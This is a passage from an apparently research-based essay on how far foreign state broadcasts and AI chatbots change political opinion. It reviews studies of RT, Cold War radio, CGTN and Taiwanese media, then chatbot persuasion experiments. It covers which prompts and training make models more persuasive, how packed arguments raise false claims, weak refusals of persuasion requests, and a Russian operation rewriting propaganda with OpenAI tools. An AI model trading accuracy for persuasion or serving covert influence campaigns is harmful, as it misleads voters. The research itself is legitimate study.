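The subject of the videos matters as much as the language. According to Mickiewicz, RT's staff hurried to buy the rights to dramatic footage, added the RT logo and made the videos easy to find through search engines. RT had its biggest success with the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Pew Research Center's *Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* lists RT's tsunami footage among the most popular news videos on YouTube that April. People who watched it were part of RT's audience but heard nothing about Russia's point of view. Mickiewicz cites a finding that Russian politics accounted for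 only 1% of RT's YouTube exposure. At that rate, 100 million views would include one million views of videos about Russian politics, from fewer than a million people, since one person can watch several times.

Political videos did sometimes draw viewers, however. An earlier count, *How Russia Today is using YouTube* by Orttung, Nelson and Livshen, sorted a month's output of 2,689 RT videos by topic. The war in Ukraine was the main subject on almost every channel except the Spanish one, and it made up 27% of the videos on the flagship channel. Its share of views was in line with the effort RT put into it, according to the version reprinted by the fact-checking site StopFake. Both findings can be true because videos about Ukraine are a different category from videos about Russian politics. RT could attract people to its version of a war already in the news more easily than to its coverage of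 Russia itself. The counts don't show whether those viewers already agreed with RT.

### Western radio in the Soviet Union

The strongest evidence that a foreign state can reach much of a population comes from the Cold War. R. Eugene Parta, who directed Radio Liberty's research on its Soviet audience, reported it in *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (2007). Western researchers could not run surveys inside the Soviet Union, so between 1972 and 1990 his group arranged interviews with more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad. Interviewers worked the questions into ordinary conversation, because a formal questionnaire would have frightened people off.

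The Soviet authorities let few people travel abroad, and those who did were more often male, urban, well educated and members of the Communist Party than the population as a whole. Parta's group corrected for this with a computer model developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimated listening among the kinds of people who seldom travelled. They concluded that about a quarter of Soviet adults heard at least one Western station in a typical week during the 1980s.

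Radio Liberty, like any broadcaster today, had an interest in reporting a large audience, and no model can fully correct for people whom nobody interviewed. But surveys that Soviet institutes had carried out for their own government, which became available after 1991, gave broadly similar results, and a government that was jamming the stations had no reason to exaggerate their popularity.

Foreign radio was one of the few ways Soviet listeners could learn what their government was hiding, because the state controlled every newspaper and station at home. Many households had a shortwave radio. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, Soviet media at first reported almost nothing, and many people learned about it from foreign broadcasts. Audiences also depended on whether the signal got through, and Radio Liberty's audience grew sharply after the Soviet Union stopped jamming it in late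 1988.

Similar conditions still produce the largest audiences. The BBC reports that 76% of the World Service's reach is in countries with little press freedom, and that its Persian service has nearly 25 million users. But a lack of free media at home does not produce a large audience if the censor can keep foreign outlets out. Reading Voice of America in China usually requires special software to get round the state's internet controls, which is much harder than tuning a radio. Where domestic news is plentiful, a foreign station is one choice among hundreds, and its audience can be as small as RT's 0.05% of British viewing.

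### Who listens, and whether they already agree

Foreign stations have tended to attract men with an interest in public affairs. The listeners in Parta's study were disproportionately educated men in cities. RT's websites and apps reached 1.40% of male and 0.73% of female internet users, and more older people than younger ones. The World Service is an exception on age, at least according to the BBC, which said in 2019 that 30% of its audience was between 15 and 24.

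Sympathy with the sponsor is harder to establish, because few audience surveys measure it. Parta's group found that people with liberal political views listened more, though many moderates listened too. Many of RT's online users may just have been curious, and a 2020 study of its Twitter followers by Rhys Crilley and colleagues is subtitled "Exposure not endorsement". Experiments with CGTN suggest that the people it persuades most are the least likely to choose it.

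USAGM says that trust scores have usually fallen as audiences have grown. This is some indirect evidence that the most sympathetic people tune in first and more doubtful ones later.

Trust in the American networks is high among their existing users in nearly every region. About nine in ten weekly users trusted Voice of America in Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Vietnam and Guatemala, and eight in ten did in Taiwan. The figures for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty were 92% in Ukraine and 88% in Belarus, but only 66% in Kazakhstan. Between 65% and 80% of each main network's users also said that its broadcasts had helped them form opinions on important issues, according to USAGM (2025). These users may include people whose existing opinions the broadcasts only confirmed.

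These trust scores cover only people who used the broadcasters. In Ukraine, 29.5% of adults used Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and 92% of those users trusted it, so about 27% of adults both used and trusted it. The same calculation gives about 9% in Belarus.

A trust score based on users can also rise because less trusting users have dropped out of the sample. Radio Free Asia's score rose from 77% to 98% in 2023, when the old Chinese survey expired. China's large audience had given the station lower ratings on a similar question about whether it increased people's knowledge of the world. In the West Bank and Gaza, the weekly reach of the American Arabic-language networks fell from 53% in January 2019 to 13.5% in August 2024, ten months into the war in Gaza. The networks' overall trust score, which includes the Palestinian territories, was 70% in 2021 and 83% in 2024. War disrupts electricity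 and broadcasting, so the fall in reach does not prove that Palestinians rejected the stations because of American policy. But anyone who did stop watching for that reason no longer counted towards the score.

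## What foreign broadcasts did to opinion

One view, represented by Wilde, is that foreign messages seldom change anyone's mind. The opposite view is that Western stations helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) reports that most scholars and policymakers accepted the second view after the Cold War, although there was little good evidence for it. Historians had written case studies of Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, and surveys had shown that listeners were more pro-Western than other people, but those views may have been why they listened.

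Later studies with better comparisons show that foreign broadcasts often changed opinions, mostly among people who already sympathised with the broadcasting country or had no firm view. Some broadcasts made opponents more hostile, and West German television seems to have increased support for the East German dictatorship.

### Places with and without a signal

When terrain or distance determines which of several similar towns can receive a station, researchers call it a natural experiment. The estimated effect is an average over all of a town's residents, including those who never tune in.

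The border between Russia and Ukraine provided one such experiment, because some Ukrainian settlements received Russian television clearly and others nearby did not receive it at all. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared how these places voted in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea and while a conflict with Russian-backed separatists was developing in the east. The study used official results and a survey that asked people what they watched, what they thought and how they voted.

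Politicians opposed to the new government in Kyiv won more votes where Russian television was available. The extra votes came from people with a record of supporting pro-Russian candidates. Voters who disliked Russia either did not change or moved further away from it, a reaction researchers call backfire. Moscow gained overall because the border region had long leaned towards pro-Russian candidates. In western Ukraine, the same programmes might have had no effect, or lost those candidates votes. The survey also showed that viewers' attitudes had changed, so Russian television did more than persuade existing sympathisers to turn out.

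Serbian public radio turned its Croatian listeners against Serbia. In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) studied Croatian villages near the front line of the 1991–95 war. They drove to 139 villages and used a portable radio to check whether Serbian public stations, which have an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity, could be heard in the centre of each. The stations could be heard in 16. In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties received about 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in those villages than in comparable ones without reception, a large difference given the parties' usual share of about 7%. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also more common in the villages with reception.

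Sixteen villages is a small sample, but the researchers found the same pattern in 417 villages, using signal strengths calculated from the terrain and transmitter positions. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect, so villages with good reception were probably not just more nationalist to begin with. The researchers also played radio clips to 80 Croatian students. Those who heard Serbian stations became more hostile to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian ones. The effect was larger for Serbian public radio than for B92, a private station with a more neutral attitude to Croats, so the content seems to have mattered more than the reminder of a former enemy.

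Many Croats in these villages listened anyway. In a small street survey, 74% of people in villages with reception said they tuned in at least sometimes. Croatian media experts told the researchers that listeners wanted other sources of information and liked the old Yugoslav songs, and heard the politics along with the music. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the broadcasts changed the votes of 3% to 4% of the people who heard them, which is low compared with other media. But the stations made their programmes for Serbs and were probably not trying to influence Croats.

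### West German television in East Germany

Scholars often cited West German television as the clearest example of foreign media undermining a dictatorship. East Germans preferred it to their own channels, it was in their language, and its political programmes paid close attention to East Germany. Kern and Hainmueller tested the idea with surveys of young people that an East German state institute had carried out between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. The results had been secret. The institute's staff handed out unmarked questionnaires in classrooms and workplaces and collected them in a sealed urn to show people that their answers were anonymous.

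Most of the Dresden district, in the south-east, was too far from the West German transmitters to receive a signal. In Dresden, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other seven districts. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden was similar to the other districts in housing, income, crime and other respects, and had voted much like them in 1946, before television. People are unlikely to have moved for better reception, since East Germans moved to another county about once in a lifetime on average.

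Viewers and non-viewers supported the regime almost equally, but comparing them is misleading because people who disliked the regime were probably keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller instead compared people in Dresden with people elsewhere, and divided the difference in support by the difference in the share who watched. This gives the effect on the roughly 62% of the sample who would watch if, and only if, they had a signal. West German television made them between 11% and 15% more supportive of the regime, or about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. They felt closer to East Germany, agreed more with how the government used its power, and were more convinced of Marxism-Leninism.

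The best explanation is entertainment. Western television made dull evenings more bearable, and viewers were clearly more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. Kern and Hainmueller found weaker evidence for another explanation, that news about Western unemployment and crime made East Germany look better by comparison. They claim only that any harm political programmes did to the regime was smaller than the benefit. The respondents were mostly teenagers and young adults, and the survey ended in February 1989, so it can't show how West German coverage of that autumn's protests affected opinion.

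### The BBC in occupied Italy

Russian television, Serbian radio and West German television mainly served viewers and listeners at home, and their signals happened to cross a border. They are therefore better evidence about foreign media in general than about stations such as Voice of America or RT, which make programmes for foreigners. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) studies an international broadcaster, the BBC's Italian service, during the German occupation of 1943–45.

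The BBC's signal reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere. Sunspots affect this differently from place to place, so reception in an Italian town could improve one month and worsen the next for reasons unrelated to the war. The researchers used Voice of America's software for predicting radio coverage to estimate the signal in each municipality every month. Nobody had counted acts of resistance, so they used the number of violent reprisals by German and Italian fascist forces against partisans and civilians who resisted as a substitute. When the signal was one standard deviation stronger, reprisals increased by almost three times the monthly average.

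Persuasion probably doesn't explain this increase. The BBC also broadcast coded phrases about parachute drops, bombing raids and troop movements, which resistance groups could act on only if they heard them. If the BBC had been winning people over, a good signal in one month should have affected resistance in later months too, but Gagliarducci and colleagues found no such effect. The fascist state radio and the Allied station in southern Italy, which mainly broadcast propaganda, had no measurable effect either. Towns with better BBC reception during the war also didn't vote differently in 1946, though the researchers consider this test less reliable.

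In a survey in Sicily in late 1943, 61% of people said they had listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month, and historians generally agree that Italians trusted it. A station can therefore be popular and trusted, and help its government win a war, without any clear lasting effect on opinion. Gagliarducci and colleagues suggest that most people willing to oppose the regime had already joined the armed brigades or supported them, so they needed information more than encouragement.

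Gagliarducci and colleagues cite two other studies of stations aimed at foreigners that did find political effects. García-Arenas found that American radio increased support for Boris Yeltsin in Russia's 1991 presidential election. Adena and colleagues found that Allied bombing made treason more common in Nazi Germany, and that the effect tended to be larger where people could hear the BBC. In both countries, events had already given listeners reasons to turn against their rulers.

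### Chinese videos in 19 countries

The best-known experiment on state media is *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), by Daniel Mattingly and colleagues. They showed real videos from Chinese and American government media to more than 6,000 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Canada. Mazzocco's *Chinese State Media Abroad* (2023) describes an earlier version in which each person watched two videos. Some saw two Chinese videos, some two American ones, and some one of each. A comparison group watched videos about nature.

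Among people who watched two Chinese videos, 54% preferred China's political system to the American one, against 16% in the comparison group. American videos increased support for the American system by only eight percentage points, partly because most people already preferred it, which left less room for an increase. People who saw one video from each country also moved towards China, but less than those who saw only Chinese videos.

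A rise from 16% to 54% can happen even if the average person's opinion changes only slightly. The published paper describes the average person as moving from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. If many people start just on the American side of the middle, a small shift can move many of them across it.

Many participants also knew very little about China. In the comparison group, 43% thought that China was a democracy, and 48% thought that its citizens had a right to free speech. Opinions that rest on so little knowledge are easier to change. People in Africa and Latin America were more likely to prefer the Chinese system, while Europeans and North Americans remained much less favourable to China even after watching its videos. The researchers asked for opinions shortly after the videos, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

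### Two weeks of The China Times

Kao's experiment in Taiwan lasted longer and measured votes as well as attitudes. It began four weeks before the January 2020 election with 2,077 adults. Kao gave half of the participants access to a website with political news from The China Times. The others received either a similar site with the paper's entertainment news or no site. Reading was optional, but for the last two weeks of the campaign, people with a site received daily reminders and could earn about five US dollars if they averaged three minutes a day on it.

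Support for Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing preferred, rose by 20.3 percentage points in the group with political news, by 8.7 among readers of entertainment news and by 7.7 among people with no site. Kao estimates the effect of the political news at 12.2 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 18.3. Entertainment news from the same paper had no such effect, so the newspaper's name alone doesn't explain the result.

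The 12.2-point figure overstates the average effect on everyone Kao invited. Only half of the people with a site ever opened it, but nearly nine in ten of those who did completed the final survey. About 46% of all participants completed it, so almost everybody left in the political news group must have used the site. If the news had no effect on people who dropped out, the average effect across everyone assigned to it would be roughly 5.6 points. Kao made the same cautious assumption as a check and still found a clear, though smaller, effect.

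Kao's other main estimate is a persuasion rate of 15.9%. This is the estimated share of people who changed their minds, among those who had not planned to vote for Han and spent at least a minute a day on the site. For comparison, Kao cites estimates of 11.6% for Fox News in the United States, 40.1% for Chinese students who read the uncensored New York Times, and 66% for an opposition television channel in Russia. A new source seems to have more influence where the government controls the other sources.

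Kao also estimates how the paper's website affected the election. If about two million people came across its articles by chance in the final two weeks, and 15.9% of those who voted switched to Han, the website added 244,000 votes, or 1.7 points of Han's 38.6% share. This is probably too high, because Kao counts each visit as a different person, and someone who follows one link from Facebook reads far less than a participant who visited every day for two weeks. But the estimate leaves out the group's printed newspaper and its two television channels. Han lost by more than 18 points, so he would have lost without the website too.

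Beijing's critics came to like both China and Han less, and this backlash seemed stronger among those who spent more time on the site. Kao looked for the reason and found no sign that critics had examined the articles especially closely for flaws. Kao did find some evidence of psychological reactance, in which people who feel that somebody is trying to control what they think take the opposite view.

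### Influencers and state media on TikTok

*Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) found that Chinese state media had the opposite effect to the one in the 19-country experiment, which two of the same researchers had run earlier. About 8,600 Americans used a copy of the TikTok app for four minutes. Some saw real TikTok videos from Chinese state outlets and officials, others saw videos by influencers whose accounts praised China, and a third group saw only videos unrelated to China or politics. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video, and the rest could skip.

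The researchers expected both kinds of Chinese content to improve opinions of China, with influencers having a larger effect than state outlets. The influencer videos did improve opinions, whether or not people could skip videos. State media worsened opinions among people who could skip. The drop was similar among people who could not, but that group was too small for a firm conclusion. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised favourability by 0.1 on a four-point scale, and each extra minute of state media lowered it by 0.05. Neither kind of video changed how many people followed a link to a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings.

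State media videos also left people angrier. The least successful showed Chinese officials criticising American policies, such as tariffs, or displayed Chinese power. The most successful influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and new infrastructure. The experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the speaker. It also provides little evidence of what a government can achieve by paying influencers, because the researchers selected accounts that praised China, whether or not they had any connection with Beijing. They estimate that a typical account earns $400 to $800 a month from this content, so some people may praise China online just for the money.

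### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether people could choose what they watched. Naoki Egami, Donald Green and colleagues (2025) found that CGTN's videos were most persuasive to the people least likely to choose them. Incerti and colleagues, who summarise the work, report that few people chose the videos and that those who did already liked China.

Small audiences greatly reduce the practical significance of the 19-country result. Before the invasion of Ukraine, RT's websites and apps reached about 1% of internet users a month. If CGTN's videos reached the same share of a population and increased support for China's system by 38 points among those viewers, support across the population would rise by about 0.4 points. The real effect would be smaller because many of those viewers would have agreed already.

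But audiences who choose freely aren't always sympathisers. Croats listened to Serbian radio, and East Germans of all kinds watched West German television. In Taiwan, Beijing's critics and supporters spent about the same amount of time on Kao's site, though Kao was paying them. Americans who could skip videos watched a larger share of the average pro-China video, whether from an influencer or state media, than of the average entertainment video. But Incerti and colleagues had put the pro-China videos into people's feeds, and such videos appear quite rarely on the real TikTok. Entertainment can attract people whom a political station would not, but it may also change what the broadcasts achieve, as it did in East Germany.

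The most consistent pattern is that the effect of foreign media depended on prior sympathy. Russian television and The China Times both persuaded people who leaned towards the country behind them, and repelled or failed to move those who opposed it. In Taiwan, people without a party shifted their views at least as much as sympathisers, and people who paid little attention to politics shifted more than those who followed it closely. Many of the sympathisers had also been undecided, so uncertainty seems to matter as much as sympathy. A broadcaster's average effect therefore depends on the mix of these groups in the target country, and the same message can succeed in one place and backfire in another.

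The subject of a broadcast matters for the same reason. Few people outside China have firm views about how well its government works, so a video about growth and stability can tell them something new. Americans have strong views about their own country, and Chinese criticism of it made them angry. Broadcasts about another country's politics can still influence its voters, as they did in Ukraine and Taiwan, but there they mainly influenced people who were sympathetic or undecided.

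Hiding the sponsor may help, as Kao suggests, but the evidence is mixed. Every article on Kao's site carried the newspaper's name, and many Taiwanese regard the paper as a mouthpiece for Beijing, though sympathisers were less likely than critics to describe it that way. Influencers did better than state media in the TikTok experiment, but they also covered different topics.

The most famous hidden campaign appears to have achieved very little. During the American election of 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no discernible effect on the attitudes or behaviour of people who saw them, according to Incerti and colleagues. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) also found little or no effect on American Twitter users in late 2017. The accounts addressed people on subjects they already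 knew well, in a country where most voters had chosen a side. But Kao lists research on RT by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter (2021) among the studies that found significant effects, so Russian campaigns aimed at Americans have produced different results.

Studies of audiences also miss any influence that passes through other media. *Chinese state media Facebook ads are linked to changes in news coverage* examined ads that Chinese state outlets bought between 2018 and 2020, which were shown 655 million times. After a sharp increase in advertising in a country, local news articles about China became slightly more positive for about a week, by 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale from −10 to 10, or roughly a tenth of the usual variation. The ads often promoted stories that state outlets were also pushing elsewhere, so they may not have caused the change. If they did, a state outlet with hardly any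 viewers might still influence what other journalists write.

### How much broadcasting achieved

The claim that broadcasting "mostly did not work" is true of whole populations but too strong for the people who watched or listened. State broadcasters and their allies could persuade people who were sympathetic, undecided or poorly informed, especially when those people had few other sources of news. They rarely converted opponents, and sometimes made them more hostile. Since most foreigners never tuned in, and those who did often agreed already, the effect on a whole country was usually small and could be the opposite of what the broadcaster wanted. Kao's generous estimate for one website was less than two points of the vote. A chatbot could therefore do better than broadcasting without being more persuasive in each conversation, if it reached undecided people who would never have chosen a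 foreign station. To do better among opponents, it would have to avoid the backlash that Russian television and The China Times provoked. The evidence is weakest on how long these effects last. The 19-country study, Kao's experiment and the TikTok experiment did not follow people for months afterwards, and the BBC's broadcasts to Italy had no measurable effect on the first election after the war.

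## How far a conversation with a chatbot moves opinion

Most chatbot experiments are designed much like the 19-country test of Chinese videos. Researchers pay people to take part, pick some at random to talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and ask for everyone's opinion within minutes. The results therefore measure the effect on people who talk with the chatbot, not how many would have started the conversation unpaid.

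### Voters in three elections

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American part, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then spent about six minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers had told the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the person's views. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

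Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him. The average of the two is 2.7 points, which is within the "2–3 points" that Vargiu and Nai give for the whole experiment. Both shifts came from conversations about the candidates' policies, and conversations about their personalities had less effect. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive.

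The 3.9-point effect was roughly four times as large as the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. But Chen, Kalla and Le object to such comparisons because the advertising figures come from earlier experiments with different participants and settings.

The effects were much larger elsewhere. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, and the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in both their attitudes to the candidates and their voting intentions. Rand called this "a shockingly large effect". *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that in the team's test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points.

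This pattern could arise because people's opinions were more settled on some subjects than on others. By 2024 most Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump, but few had thought much about psychedelic drugs, which also divided the parties less sharply. Foreign broadcasts also worked best on people without firm views. However, the samples, candidates and political systems all differed, so we can't tell from the experiments which difference mattered.

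### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest experiment compared methods of persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues, collecting 76,977 responses from British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different training afterwards were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing power would add.

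They also tried two ways of training for persuasion. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. Using a second model to choose the best of several draft replies raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9. The same method added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. The second model learned from 56,283 British conversations, so a government using the method on a foreign public would need to collect similar data there or hope that the British results apply.

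The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political campaigners favour did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and the two exchange personal experiences. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

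Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of why some versions of the chatbot persuaded more than others. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and each additional claim that a fact-checker could test went with a gain of about 0.3 points. Petrova reports that chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments lost more than half their effect when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

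Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this more directly by having AI systems compete with skilled humans. Champion debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds over it, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, coached debaters matched it. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. People also thought its arguments weaker and said they had learned less. This shows that much of the chatbot's advantage over people comes from how much it can write in a few minutes, though the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the replies all at once, so it doesn't prove that having fewer claims caused the drop in persuasion.

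The main evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Kalla and Le, who gave the same fact-heavy instructions to newer models in two experiments with Americans and found no gain overall. In the second experiment, the instructions cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people taking the chatbot's side from 20 percentage points to 11, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about three. The researchers then had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion techniques. Quoting sources and numbers had almost no relation to how much people's opinions changed. Urging people to act, such as by signing a petition or calling their representative, had the strongest relation, while directly confronting their arguments was associated with smaller changes. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may well urge action more often when the person is already starting to agree.

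They also criticise the test in which Lin and colleagues forbade the use of facts, since a model that has to avoid facts may simply argue badly. But a rating for named sources and figures doesn't count every claim a chatbot makes, so both sets of findings could be right. Newer models may also supply plenty of information without being told to. It seems safe to say that a chatbot persuades better when it has a lot to say, and that a prompt that works on one model can make another less persuasive.

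### The cost in accuracy

The methods that persuaded people most in Britain also produced more errors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had an AI model with web access check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to pack its arguments with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

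They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move the average person by 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average version. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate, since GPT-4.5 made more false claims than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

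The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Rand guesses that a chatbot pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that errors may also arise because models have more information about some positions than others. In all three countries where Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates, those supporting the right-leaning one made more inaccurate claims, despite the same instructions to stay factual. A chatbot can also mislead by leaving things out, even if its claims are accurate.

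People in the later contest with human experts could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought that their partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims left people feeling as well informed as true ones did. So a government that didn't care about accuracy would face little penalty for its errors unless someone checked the claims afterwards, as rival journalists have always done with state broadcasts. Thousands of private conversations, each with different claims, are harder to check than a radio bulletin.

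Accuracy also depends on which model an operator chooses. In the contest with humans, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. A state broadcaster that wanted a truthful chatbot could therefore have one, though limiting it to claims that editors could defend would probably make it a few points less persuasive.

### Differences between models

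Chen, Kalla and Le ran the most direct comparison of leading commercial models. In November 2025 they assigned 6,157 Americans to a control group or to a conversation about raising the federal minimum wage or allowing illegal immigrants to pay the lower in-state rate for college. The chatbot always argued against the person's existing opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these overall figures overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. Claude had also ranked first and Grok last in an August experiment with earlier models.

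The models moved people further when they argued for the policy than when they argued against it. Models may make better liberal arguments, or the conservatives in the sample may have been easier to persuade. The researchers can't separate these explanations, because the side the chatbot took depended on each person's existing opinion.

The companies' safeguards rarely blocked the researchers' requests. In the August experiment every chatbot complied, and in November the only refusal came from Claude, which set out both sides instead. Both issues were ordinary domestic debates, so we can't tell from these experiments how the models would respond to a request to promote a foreign government.

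### From opinions to actions

A government may want to change what foreigners do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots can do this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Chatbots spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

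Participants were more likely to sign a petition than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They also gave a little more of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. These effects are comparable to or larger than many that researchers have measured for face-to-face canvassing and direct messages.

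The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few versions, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second to be distinguishable from chance. The results are therefore evidence against a strong link, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

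The results for individual strategies are better evidence of a real difference between changing opinions and gaining signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. A version that could mix all the strategies, including emotional appeals, concrete plans and gradually larger requests, raised signatures by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. The researchers compare this to the distinction campaigners draw between persuasion and mobilisation.

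If the same holds abroad, a foreign government's chatbot could get its sympathisers to act without changing anyone's mind. The BBC's wartime broadcasts to Italy may have worked this way, since they seem to have affected what committed people did more than what the public believed. But a signature takes little effort, and none of these results shows that a chatbot could bring people out to protest or change how they vote.

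AI systems also did well on the slightly harder test of persuading people to give money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years.

### How long the effect lasts

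Several teams have surveyed their participants again later, and each found that much of the effect had faded. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect in their experiments remained after roughly a month.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who recontacted 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People whom an AI system had persuaded to donate were no more generous than others when given a new choice about four and a half months later.

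The fact that some of the effect remained after ten months suggests that people hadn't simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The lasting effect is small in practice, though. If one adult in twenty had a single such conversation and responded as the British participants did, average opinion would move by about 0.65 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that would remain ten months later. To sustain the effect, a government would have to bring people back for more conversations, just as a station needs regular listeners. Nobody has shown whether a second or tenth conversation on the same subject adds to the effect of the first or merely restores it.

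Comparing how long the effects last can't show whether chatbots persuade better than broadcasts. The experiments on foreign media had no long follow-up, and the studies of Serbian radio and West German television measured the result of years of listening and watching.

### Machine-written propaganda

Researchers tested whether a language model could write propaganda before they tested conversations. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, write new articles making the same points, for example that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. In December 2021 they showed the articles to 8,221 Americans.

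Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with its main point, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Agreement reached 52.7% when a person improved GPT-3's instructions and kept only the best article on each subject. The worry at the time was that propagandists could produce far more material with fewer staff.

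DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites, and then it began using OpenAI's technology to rewrite them with a political slant. Some articles accidentally included the instructions to write cynically about the American government and NATO. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after the change. Afterwards, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey of 880 Americans, the new articles about the war in Ukraine were about as persuasive as the old ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

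AI therefore let this operation publish more articles, each as persuasive as before. That may matter less than it sounds, since most propaganda is short of readers rather than articles. DC Weekly's success came from a few invented stories that tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The remaining articles mainly helped the site look like a real newspaper.

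Goldstein and colleagues' experiment is now mostly of historical interest as a test of AI, because GPT-3 is several generations old and participants read its articles without being able to converse with it. Later work has tested conversations and far better models, and has included evidence from a working campaign. But the result for the original propaganda is still useful, because it shows what ordinary human-written articles can do when researchers recruit people to read them.

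### Conversation against a one-way message

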